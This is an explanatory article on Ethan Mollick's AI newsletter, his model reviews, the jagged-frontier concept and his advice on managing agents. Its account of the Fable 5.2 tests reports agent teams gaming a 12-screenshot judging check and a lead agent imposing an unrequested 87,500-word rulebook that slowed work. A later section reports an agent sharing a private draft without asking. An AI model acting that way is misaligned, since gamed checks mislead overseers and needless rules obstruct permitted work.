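# One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick's newsletter on using AI

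## What the newsletter is, who reads it and how it tests AI models

One Useful Thing is a free newsletter on the publishing platform Substack. Its author, Ethan Mollick, teaches management at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. He uses the newsletter to try out new AI models and draw lessons for work, education and daily life. He posts about every two weeks. Many posts review a newly launched model. The rest are mostly essays on how work and teaching are changing, with an occasional guide to which AI product to use.

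Mollick started the newsletter in November 2022. According to the podcast site Metacast, he planned to cover a different management paper in every post until ChatGPT turned him, in his words, from "an AI-skeptic to an AI-believer". He had little time to follow that plan, because ChatGPT launched the same month, just after the newsletter began, according to a 2024 post that Downes.ca reproduces in part.

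In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, Mollick tells readers that he writes every post himself and asks an AI for feedback only after he has a complete draft. He does use AI for some charts and pictures. He disclosed to readers that a model from the AI company Anthropic did the research and drew the graphs for *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), working from a couple of sentences of suggestions.

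Wharton's profile page lists Ethan Mollick as an associate professor who studies the effects of AI on work, entrepreneurship and education. He also co-directs Wharton's Generative AI Labs, which build prototypes and run experiments on how people can use AI. He has written two books alongside the newsletter. *Co-Intelligence* (2024) dates from the time of chatbots, when a person guided the AI through each step. *Co-Existence* (October 20, 2026) is about agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or code.

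### Readers

Outside trackers put the newsletter's readership at more than 400,000 in spring 2026. YesPress' *Ethan Mollick* gave 429,000 subscribers in April and State of AI's *Adjacent Voice* gave 424,000 in May, so the exact number is uncertain. Very few subscribers pay. SideStack's directory entry, *One Useful Thing*, lists a little over 1,000 paying subscribers and more than 300,000 free ones. A paid subscription costs $10 a month and includes no extra posts.

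Likes give a rough idea of the growth of *One Useful Thing*. In spring 2024, the recent posts on its archive page had roughly 200 to 360 likes each. By early November 2026, the same page showed 2,218 for the June review of Anthropic's Claude Fable and 1,392 for an October essay, *The Dot and the Swarm*. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, since the 2024 posts were only days or weeks old. Practical posts do especially well. A February 2026 guide to choosing an AI had 1,974 likes on the newsletter's home page by May.

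Mollick's books reach people who may never read the newsletter. *Co-Intelligence* was a New York Times bestseller, and *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* listed it among the year's best books. Mollick told readers in November 2026 that *Co-Existence* had made the New York Times bestseller list two weeks in a row. TIME included him in its 2024 list of the most influential people in AI.

It is harder to say who the subscribers are, and the best available evidence is who cites the posts. Teachers clearly cite them. Joanne Meier, on the University of Virginia's teaching site, recommends the newsletter to instructors because each post "tackles a topic instructors are probably thinking about". The evidence for managers is thinner, though State of AI reports that Substack ranked the newsletter 17th in its business category. Technical readers follow it too. The software developer Simon Willison's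 blog has a page of *27 posts tagged "ethan-mollick"*, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) began a long model review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, with Mollick's verdict.

### How a test works

Mollick typically starts testing a model before the public can use it. AI companies give him early access to their frontier models, the most capable at the time. He had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, then to Claude Fable in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 that November.

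Mollick then writes a prompt, the instruction a user gives a model, and keeps it ambitious and vague. In the post *GPT-5 It Just Does Stuff*, he describes asking GPT-5, in one careless line, for a program to design brutalist buildings. A couple of minutes later he had a working 3D city builder, and from then on he typed little more than variations of "make it better". Other trials are stricter one-shot tests, in which the model gets a single prompt and no later correction. A vague request requires the model to plan the work as well as do it, so a good result is evidence that it can do both.

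Next he publishes the models' answers. To show what GPT-5.5 could do, he gave the same prompt to models ranging from OpenAI's o3, then a year old, to Kimi K2.6, at the time the best model anyone could download and run. The prompt asked for a 3D simulation of a harbor town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD that looked beautiful and gave the user some control. One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* links to a public gallery of all the answers. Mollick thought only GPT-5.5 Pro modelled a town that evolved, while the other models just replaced old buildings with new ones. GPT-5.5 Pro took 20 minutes, compared with 33 for the previous version. Readers can open the gallery and disagree with him, which is probably the best feature of the method.

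Mollick gives his verdict last, and it is most useful when he knows the field. He has studied crowdfunding since the early 2010s and had hundreds of old data files he had never turned into a paper. He gave them to GPT-5.5 and asked it to find an interesting hypothesis, test it and write the paper. After four prompts he had a paper with a real literature review and sound statistics, which he would have been happy to get from a second-year doctoral student. He also thought the hypothesis was not that interesting and saw the standard problems with inferring causes. Someone outside the field would have struggled to see these weaknesses and might have been more impressed.

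### The otter and the library

Mollick's best-known test started as a joke. On a flight with broken wifi, he typed "otter on a plane using wifi" into an image generator. The results went viral, and he has given new image models the same prompt ever since. His 2025 newsletter post *The recent history of AI in 32 otters* compares results from one generator, Midjourney. At the start of 2022, it produced melted fur. By the end of that year it produced a recognizable otter with too many fingers, and in 2023 a photorealistic one at a strange keyboard. Lighting and pose improved in 2024, and by 2025 the photorealism was excellent.

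Because the prompt stays the same, anyone can easily see the change. Mollick shows the best of the first four images from every model, which keeps the comparison between years reasonably fair but doesn't show how often a model fails. A model that got one otter right in four would look the same as one that got all four right. His GPT-5 post shows how much results can vary between runs. When he asked for the otter as a drawing in code, GPT-5 treated the job as easy about two thirds of the time and answered at once with a poor picture. On the other runs it spent several seconds on the problem and drew a much better one, so a reviewer who tried only once could have reported either result.

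A reader commenting under the GPT-5.5 review raised a different objection, that the otter prompt measures what a system can produce but not whether it understands what it produces. This reader had asked 12 AI systems whether to walk or drive to a carwash 100 feet away, where the right answer is to drive because the car has to be there. The reader counted 6 passes and 10 outright failures in 29 runs. The objection applies less to one variant of the otter test, in which Mollick had language models draw the animal in TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams. To do this, a model has to work out where each shape goes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed it in 2025, though it put the otter on the plane's wing.

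In October 2026 Mollick said the otter test "has fallen". The prompt no longer distinguishes the leading models once they can all draw the otter, so his more recent trials are larger.

One of these came in September 2026, when he asked Claude Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the library of Umberto Eco, the Italian novelist and scholar, in 3D. Eco kept tens of thousands of books in a Milan apartment. The AI could not find a floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of each bookcase from Eco's foundation, and two library catalogues. It read the spines frame by frame, inferred how the rooms fitted together, and placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots. Each book is marked as certain, guess or unknown, and fog covers the bookcases that no camera reached. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) estimated that the work would have taken researchers, coders and designers weeks.

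The marks are the most useful part for anyone checking the work, because they separate what the AI read from what it guessed. But the AI made the marks itself. The figure of 5,000 also includes any books it misidentified, and someone would have to compare a sample of spines with the catalogues to estimate how many. Mollick acknowledges that readers can spot plenty of flaws in this and similar projects. He adds that he chose the projects himself and knew enough about Eco to see where the AI went wrong.

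### The same professor's controlled studies

Mollick also does careful testing at the Wharton lab. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) began a series on how a prompt's wording affects the answer. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on doctoral-level science questions, according to a summary by The AI Leadership Forum. They repeated each test 100 times, according to Jarroba's *Tricks for Using AI Well*.

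Meincke and colleagues found that the same model can give dramatically different results after small changes in the prompt or the scoring method. To see the effect of scoring, suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60 out of 100 tries. It passes if passing requires a majority of correct answers and fails if it requires a perfect score.

Later studies from the lab examined popular prompting advice. One tested "expert personas", prompts that tell a model to act like a world-class specialist, on six models with graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that the personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Another study, listed in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, challenged the assumption that telling a model to reason step by step always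 helps.

The newsletter's trials look loose compared with this work. Each rests on one or a few runs, with a single judge and no scoring rule fixed in advance. Mollick also picks tasks that will look good in a post, so readers see something close to a model's best work. For *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he asked the model for "the most impressive thing" he could share. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026), he explained that many of the strongest results would interest only a few readers, so he showed some games instead.

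One genuine success is enough to show that a model *can do* a task, and a hundred repetitions would add little, but it is weak evidence that the model will do the task reliably for other people in ordinary use. The lab's own results support this. However, the lab's method needs short questions with known answers, so it can't be used for a task like Umberto Eco's library, which has no answer key.

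Mollick judges the models' work himself, and this has become a greater weakness as the models have improved. He can catch visible problems in a large project, but has to take much of the rest on trust. In June 2026 he had Claude Fable build a map of travel times from various cities, for which it gathered more than 2,200 specific flights along with rail schedules and road speeds. He noticed that Greenland and other remote places had only estimated times, and told the model to find real ones. But he also wrote that he could not see the details of its decisions, and that the process would be too long to be worth following anyway.

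### Money, access and independence

Mollick discloses his ties to AI labs in notes at the end of some reviews. In August 2025 he wrote that he takes no money from any AI lab, has no agreements with them except non-disclosure agreements, and does not show them posts in advance. In his April 2026 review of GPT-5.5, he repeated that he takes no money from AI labs and added that OpenAI had not seen the post. In Topol and Mollick's *Ethan Mollick on AI* (2026), a recorded conversation, the physician Eric Topol also said that Mollick tests models independently and without funding from AI companies.

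These statements cover the labs, but Mollick has other ties to business. Wharton's profile says he advises many organizations, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence* reports he advises startups and is in regular contact with AI industry leaders. He also sells books about AI, so he has some stake in the subject seeming important.

Early access can influence a reviewer more subtly than payment. The companies decide who gets it, so a reviewer who wants the next model early has a reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, so such access is not rare, but companies can stage-manage it heavily. Willison (2025) described OpenAI's preview of GPT-5 for five developers, who spent a couple of paid hours trying the model while a professional camera crew filmed them. Willison had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video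 release first.

Early access could bias Mollick's reviews. All four of the early-access reviews described here open with strong praise. He called GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 each "a big deal", Fable "a very real leap" and Fable 5.2 "very impressive". A reviewer swayed by the companies would write that, but an honest one might well have done the same, because models were improving fast in those months. It counts in his favor that he also reports faults. In the GPT-5.5 review he complains at some length about the model's fiction, including its habit of calling characters "Mara". On balance, his choice of tasks probably skews his reviews more than any wish to please the companies does.

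Readers who can pay can also run the tests themselves once a model is public. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstrations convincing but could not afford to repeat them. That judgment therefore depended on "assuming Mollick's honesty", which Downes thought was fair. In *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, Turner (2026) describes giving the model a lightly adapted version of Mollick's prompt the day after the post. The model produced a working web page that turns a typed sentence into DNA and reassembles it from error-ridden fragments. This took one prompt and about 15 minutes, and used about 5% of the weekly allowance on a $20-a-month plan.

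## The jagged frontier, or why AI is strong at some tasks and weak at similar ones

Mollick's best-known idea is the jagged frontier, the uneven boundary between the tasks AI does well and the tasks it does badly. A human student's success falls fairly steadily as tasks get harder for people, since almost anyone who can solve a differential equation can also add fractions. An AI model's success goes up and down instead, so it may do something few people could manage and then fail at something a child finds easy.

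The website for Mollick's *Co-Existence* shows the frontier as a wall on a map, with the tasks AI can do inside it. Tasks farther from the center are harder for people. Winning a gold medal at the Math Olympiad and drafting a legal brief as good as an expensive attorney's are both far from the center but inside the wall. Reliably counting the objects in a picture and knowing when to say "I don't know" are near the center but outside the wall.

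Jaggedness is easy to confuse with unreliability, where a model succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture every time is consistent, but its frontier still has a dent there. Running a task several times and taking the most common answer can help with unreliability, but it won't fix a consistent mistake. Jaggedness also differs from general weakness. A model that could do everything a ten-year-old can and nothing harder would be weak, but its frontier would be smooth, so people could predict where it would fail.

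The frontier is jagged partly because models lack some abilities people take for granted. The main example in Mollick's December 2025 post *The Shape of AI* is memory. A language model does not learn permanently from a new task as an employee would. The frontier's shape also depends on what AI companies choose to improve. Models got better at math quickly, for example, once their weakness at it had become an obvious obstacle.

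In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives a strange example of jaggedness. An AI model running a small shop for Anthropic employees sometimes made up its payment address, so it could not receive the money. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It once told a customer that it would be waiting by the store in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

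### The consulting experiment

The term "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a working paper with Mollick as one of nine authors, first reported the experiment. The journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026 (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026).

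In the experiment, 758 consultants first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then assigned them at random to work with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. Senior BCG staff had designed the tasks to resemble the consultants' normal work, and the firm uses some versions of them to screen job applicants.

Eighteen tasks, from creative to analytical work, lay inside the frontier. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks and finished them 25.1% faster on average. Their work was also better, by about 40% according to the online summary *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

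The researchers chose one further task to lie outside the frontier, a business case in which consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with evidence from interviews. According to the same summary, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, against 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. The paper's abstract describes consultants with AI as "19% less likely" to be correct, which is a gap of about 19 percentage points. The overview of prompting did not solve the problem.

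The 84.5% makes this a case of jaggedness. Most consultants could do the task, so it was not especially hard for people, yet GPT-4 led many of them to a wrong answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the consultants relied on it too much, even though they were working in their own field. People find it hard to distrust a plausible answer from a tool that has just done similar work well.

The experiment provides little evidence of how common such tasks are, because the researchers picked this one knowing that GPT-4 would fail at it. Its numbers are also out of date, since GPT-4 is several generations old. But the experiment assigned participants randomly, so it is still good evidence that skilled people can fail to see where the frontier lies.

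In the study, a task is inside the frontier if *people using AI* do it better than people without it, but on Mollick's later *Co-Existence* map, a task is inside if *the AI* does it well. A task can be inside by the first definition and outside by the second, because a model that fails at a task alone may still help someone who knows enough to catch its mistakes.

### Bottlenecks

A model may do most of a job very well but be unable to do the rest. Mollick calls the part that keeps it from finishing a bottleneck. In *The Shape of AI*, his main example is a study that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The AI screened more than 146,000 citations, read the papers, extracted the data and ran the statistics. In two days it reproduced and updated 12 reviews, work that would normally take about 12 years, and it was more accurate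 than human reviewers.

But the AI could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data. Mollick says these limits accounted for less than 1% of the errors. Someone who knew how such reviews work still had to handle those cases, so the researchers could not automate the whole job.

A bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up a job. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI makes nine of them instant while a person does the last hour at the old pace. The job is now ten times faster, and a better AI can't speed it up further unless it takes over some of that last hour. If the person needs another hour to check the AI's work, the job is only five times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of a job instant, the job gets at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster, which is twice as fast for half the job and a hundred times for 99%. Computer engineers know this as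 Amdahl's law.

By this formula, the bottleneck in the Cochrane study took very little time. Going from 12 work-years to two days is a speed-up of more than a thousand times, so if the two days include the human part, that part was less than a thousandth of the original work. A bottleneck can therefore rule out full automation and still leave people very little to do.

A bottleneck can also disappear quickly. Emailing authors is not intellectually hard, and by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 was asking Mollick for permission to send public-records requests to local governments. Other bottlenecks don't depend on the AI's ability. A model may find promising drugs ten times faster, but clinical trials still need patients, and regulators still have to review the results.

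Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electrical systems developed and used it for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Once AI companies fix such a problem, many abilities can improve together. Mollick's example is making slides. AI models could already summarize a book well in 2025, but they had to build each slide by writing code, and the slides looked dull. Then Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw a whole slide as one picture, with readable text. The summaries had been good for over a year, and AI could now turn them into attractive presentations, though users could not yet edit the slides. Mollick advises readers to watch these bottlenecks rather than benchmarks.

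Whole companies can be bottlenecks too. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive in a year, but the company as a whole has had no such boom. These are impressions rather than measurements, and executives may exaggerate. The formula predicts this pattern if a fast team still has to wait for everyone else.

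### Jagged AGI and the Fable 5.2 tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many competing definitions. For his November 2026 review of Fable 5.2, Mollick chose a fairly narrow one, an AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work a person can do on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many.

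By this definition, he judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or Jagged AGI. He had used the term "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He then meant an AI that was superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to tell where it worked. In November 2026 he wrote that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made it harder to describe.

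Mollick tested Fable in several fields, and its clearest success was with hardware. He owned a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, and he asked Fable to turn it into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps to learn how to light the keys in different colors and detect each turn of the knob or push of the joystick. It then wrote six games that worked on the first try.

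He then told it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter-like service that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects cities are planning. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues, and estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the test before the business opened, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them poor value, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well Fable can run a business.

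Fable needed more correction when Mollick asked it for a fun version of a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. The first attempt was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course website with tests. The second was a children's game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. After more feedback, Fable produced a site covering all 35 major works on the reading list, which Mollick thought would have taken people months. Fable made each fix in minutes but had not identified any of the problems itself.

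The research test went wrong in a similar way. Mollick asked Fable to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship and write a paper on it. The paper first struck him as better than what he expects of a second-year doctoral student, according to *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an account of the post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mowshowitz called the research "actually interesting and useful". But Fable answered every criticism by adding another analysis and never removed anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

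The largest test was a collection of 3D worlds, which a lead agent and teams of other agents drew entirely in code. They made 328 in the first two days. The quality varied, and three teams separately built animal cyclones, one of reindeer, one of manta rays and one of storks. Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had.

The agents turned this into an exam. A new version of a world had to beat the old one in 12 screenshots, with AI judges voting blind. Teams soon learned to fix only what those 12 screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, then added a new rule for every new problem. Twelve days later the agents had an 87,500-word rulebook that nobody had asked for, and getting one world approved took about a day. Mollick had Fable set up a second team as outside consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but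 output recovered from about a dozen worlds a day to more than 30.

Nearly every project had AI critics, checkers or judges. 凤凰网 reports that they found and fixed faults, but none checked whether the work had become too long, repetitive or no fun. Mollick had to check that himself. He sees this as the main remaining gap, because part of being an expert is knowing when your own work is not good enough.

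These tests don't fully support the phrase "almost AGI". Mollick defines AGI by comparison with most human experts, but he compared the business plan with MBA students' work and the paper with a doctoral student's. The only work he explicitly described as expert-level was a short film that Fable made in code.

It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from jaggedness. Mollick admits that his vague instruction to polish the worlds led to the rulebook, and he could not always tell whether the AI lacked taste or he had failed to say what he wanted. Human organizations also produce too many rules. A fair test would give human experts the same vague instructions and see how often they went wrong. Even with those instructions, though, few experts would submit a 182-page paper without considering whether it was too long.

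### Do models still make things up?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact, and its figures complicate the claim that hallucinations are no longer the main problem. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, published in November 2026, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published that October, put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

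These percentages are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of everything it writes. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 20, it gives about 12 wrong answers and admits ignorance about 8 times. That is still a lot of errors for someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong.

None of the four figures is for Fable 5.2, so they do not refute Mollick directly. His tests also let the model look things up. For the Auden site, it had agents compare claims with the sources, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked the site himself and with other AIs. His claim is probably right for long projects like this one, where the AI has sources and checks its work. For a quick factual question, the choice of model matters a lot. *Co-Existence* puts knowing when to say "I don't know" outside the frontier, and the figures for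 OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fit that, but Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, seems to have largely learned it.

### Whether the gaps will close

The writer Tomas Pueyo has argued that jaggedness will stop mattering because human ability is mostly fixed, while AI's is growing fast. An AI may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but it could still become better than any person at both.

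In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick replies that some abilities may hardly grow at all. He cites a group of scientists who tried to map AI's abilities and found rapid progress in reading, math and reasoning but very little in memory. He also replies that even a small gap can become a bottleneck and keep people necessary.

Since he wrote that, the evidence on specific weaknesses has mostly favored Pueyo. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive puzzles, with a paper of the same name. At the time, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In eight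 months, the gap between people and the leading models had shrunk from almost 100 points to between 0 and 30. Some of the remaining gap came from the setup, since Astra did so much better on the adapted one.

Other gaps closed too. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave basic math as an example of a task that was surprisingly hard for some language models, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mollick had also expected that people would need to design how groups of agents work together. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he admits that he was wrong and that AI learned to organize the work itself.

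Long-form writing has improved less clearly. In April 2026 Mollick complained about GPT-5.5's fiction, and in November he had a 182-page paper and a consultants' report he could not get through. Mowshowitz still prefers Opus 5.5 to the more powerful Fable 5.2 for editing, and notes that Opus keeps a lead on two benchmarks in which a judge evaluates the finished work, while Fable made large gains on some others. This evidence is thin and partly a matter of taste, but it suggests that gaps close fastest where a computer can score the answer, because companies can then train for it and see whether they have succeeded. Qualities such as whether a paper is too long are much harder to score.

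If so, Pueyo is likely to be right about most weaknesses that someone can turn into a test, and Mollick's reply will hold longest for judgment, physical work and institutions that move at their own speed. But even where people remain necessary, they may have much less work to do. The Cochrane reviews still needed an expert, but for a tiny fraction of the original 12 years of work.

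## Advice on working and learning with AI, and the evidence for it

AI's abilities are uneven, which Mollick calls the "jagged frontier," so anyone who uses it has to decide which parts of a job to hand over. He describes three ways of working with AI. In centaur work, a clear line separates the person's tasks from the AI's. In cyborg work, the person and the AI pass small pieces of the same task back and forth. A conjurer hands a whole job to agents and judges the result.

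A centaur writing a report on the market for electric cargo bikes might choose the questions, interview shop owners and pick the statistical methods, then have AI summarize the trade press and draw the charts. A cyborg would write the report with AI, perhaps starting a paragraph, asking for ten ways to finish it and rewriting the best one. A conjurer would give AI agents a few sentences about the report's purpose, come back to a finished draft and ask for improvements.

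Mollick used the two older methods, centaur and cyborg work, for his book *Co-Intelligence*, as he explains in *I, Cyborg* (2024). He often read technical papers as a centaur, because he thought AI was better than he was at summarizing them but worse at understanding them. When he got stuck on a paragraph, he worked as a cyborg and asked AI for ten versions in four styles. He rarely kept any of the text, but it helped him start writing again. He also created a pompous AI reader called Ozymandias to tell him what to cut.

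Mollick added the conjurer after the first real coding agents arrived in late 2025. He wrote in October 2026 that the older methods both keep a person in the loop, but "you can only be in so many loops at once". He still drafted every chapter of *Co-Existence* himself. But he had an agent build the book's website from a few instructions, the cover and a copy of the text, according to *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*. The site took minutes, including his corrections, while the previous book's site had taken him hours.

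Conjurers don't see exactly how the work gets done. In September 2026, Mollick gave GPT-6 Astra his book and asked for a trailer. The model built an animated scene in Blender, a 3D modeling program he had not known it could operate, and produced a film with voices and music in 45 minutes. He then asked for an action-movie version. He never made a production decision or knew exactly how the model was working. This matters little for a trailer, because anyone can judge it by watching. In the market report, an invented interview or a sales figure from the wrong year would look like the accurate material, and a conjurer would not know where to check.

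People may also want to keep doing some work that AI could do. *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice* (Arnold, 2026) applies the three categories to academic work. Arnold would never let AI do the first reading and labeling of interview data, because a researcher has to know the data, but might use AI to refine the labels later. But a week's circulars can go straight to AI for a briefing.

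Leslie (2026), in *Why I Don't Believe In Centaurs*, objects that writing and thinking are too intertwined to divide. People accused of publishing AI text often reply that the ideas were theirs and AI only helped with the execution. Leslie thinks they are deceiving themselves if AI did much of the drafting, or even the brainstorming, though he uses it for proofreading and research. Mollick works in a similar way, finishing a draft before he asks for feedback. The objection matters less for a market report, because its readers mostly want it to be accurate.

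### Mollick's change of mind about managing agents

In January 2026 Mollick thought that working with agents was mainly a management skill. He had just taught a class of mostly executive MBA students, who had four days to create a startup with AI. Few had coded before. In *Management as AI superpower*, he estimated that they got about ten times further than earlier students had in a semester. He thought they did so well because their experience had taught them how to define a task and how to tell when a financial model or medical report was wrong.

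The same post explains when delegating a task to AI saves time. Suppose the task takes a person *H* hours, prompting the AI and checking its work takes *A* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. Someone who tries the AI once, and does the task by hand if it fails, saves *pH* − *A* hours on average, so delegating saves time if *p* is greater than *A*/*H*. If prompting and checking take 40 minutes, the AI has to succeed more than two times in three to save time on a one-hour task, but only more than one time in fifteen on a ten-hour task.

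Mollick took his numbers from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which expert judges compared AI's work with that of experienced professionals. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, and the AI's answers took an hour to check. GPT-5.2 tied or beat the professionals 72% of the time. With these numbers, the formula gives a saving of about four hours. Mollick says three hours, which would fit if prompting and waiting took another hour. Both figures assume the person notices every failure.

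He therefore advised writing better instructions that state the goal, the limits of the AI's authority and what counts as finished. He also expected people to work out how groups of agents should be organized, much as a founder builds a company.

By October he thought this last part was wrong. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick writes that he "fell prey to The Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat systems built on human know-how. Chess is a standard example, where brute computing power and general learning methods made carefully encoded chess knowledge irrelevant. Similarly, people built elaborate prompt templates to lead models through a task, but newer models planned the steps better themselves.

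Mollick had raised the possibility more than a year earlier, in July 2025, when he wrote in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* that people would soon find out whether the lesson applied widely to work. A reader commenting under the January post also cited the lesson, arguing that AI could help write the instructions and do the first round of checking.

Mollick changed his mind after OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026, that its AI had produced a proof solving the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI used a swarm, a large group of agents that divide up a problem and exchange messages with little human direction. It gave groups of agents different problems, then moved the effort to Navier-Stokes as they made progress. Its coding agent, Codex, passed the best ideas between groups. The agents did the rest in 88 hours,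 sending about 2.7 million messages, or eight to nine a second, too many for a human manager to read.

Mollick saw the same thing on a small scale. Codex started three agents when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for a post. After he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents and organized them itself.

Mathematics suits a swarm because the goal is clear and others can check the proof. When Fable 5.2's agents had to polish 3D worlds, they ended up with the 87,500-word rulebook. AI can evidently set up a large team, but the team may still go wrong if nobody has defined success well.

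Much of the January advice therefore still applies. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Mollick listed four skills for managing agents: specifying goals, providing context, dividing up tasks and giving feedback. Agents now divide up the tasks and increasingly find the context. For example, one of Mollick's personal agents noticed that he had put the wrong project number in an email about a permit, and drafted a correction. People still have to decide what the work is for and whether the result is good enough.

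### Four human advantages

In *The Overhang*, Mollick names four advantages that help people get more out of AI: deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and agency. Deep knowledge is expertise so thorough that it has become intuition, as when an accountant glances at a spreadsheet and sees that something is wrong. Wide knowledge is knowing enough about many methods to ask for them, which helps because AI tends not to suggest them. For example, AI often puts small headlines above the main headlines on webpages. Someone who knows that designers call these "eyebrows" can tell it to stop.

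Mollick's trailer took both agency, the drive to start something, and taste, a feeling for what is good. He had the idea and rejected the model's first joke.

Deep knowledge has the most evidence behind it. Mollick cites research from Anthropic suggesting that experts get more and better work out of AI. But GPT-4 misled the BCG consultants in their own field, so expertise doesn't guarantee good results. Taste and agency are harder to measure, and their place on the list is based mostly on his own experience.

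### Why companies gain less than their best employees

Companies don't automatically benefit when their employees get faster. In *Making AI Work* (2025), Mollick reported that over 40% of American workers admitted using AI at work, while typically only about 20% of a company's staff used its official chatbot. He calls people who hide their AI use "secret cyborgs". They may fear punishment or layoffs, or expect to be given more work if they finish faster.

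His remedy is "Leadership, Lab, and Crowd". Leaders describe what work will look like, say which experiments they allow, and reward people who share what they find. The crowd is the employees, who know their jobs well enough to discover by trial and error where AI helps. The lab is a central team, including enthusiasts from the crowd, that quickly turns these discoveries into tools for everyone. Mollick also wants the lab to test models on the company's own tasks and to build processes that AI can't yet run, so the lab can try each new model in them immediately.

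In November 2026, Mollick added that AI is still "single-player", so a company whose 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI just has 10,000 private accounts. He and his collaborator Lilach Mollick sort the alternatives by whether AI takes part in the work or serves as shared infrastructure, and by how much the organization has to change.

| | Keeps roughly the same structure | Changes the organization deeply |
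|---|---|---|
| **AI takes part in the work** | AI as a teammate | Dark and twilight factories |
| **AI is shared infrastructure** | Shared skills | Organizational operating system |

A "dark factory", in manufacturing, is a plant that needs so few people that it can run with the lights off.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, describes an AI agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. The agent had its own account and could file bugs, schedule meetings or message people without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, deliberately including both fans and skeptics.

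Qadri and colleagues found that the agent struggled with the unwritten rules of teamwork. In one incident Mollick retells, someone asked in passing about progress on a poster, and the agent shared the draft, though the person making it still wanted to keep it private. In another, it bothered senior people with minor problems. Users disagreed about what the agent was and how to treat it, and they felt it should earn its independence gradually.

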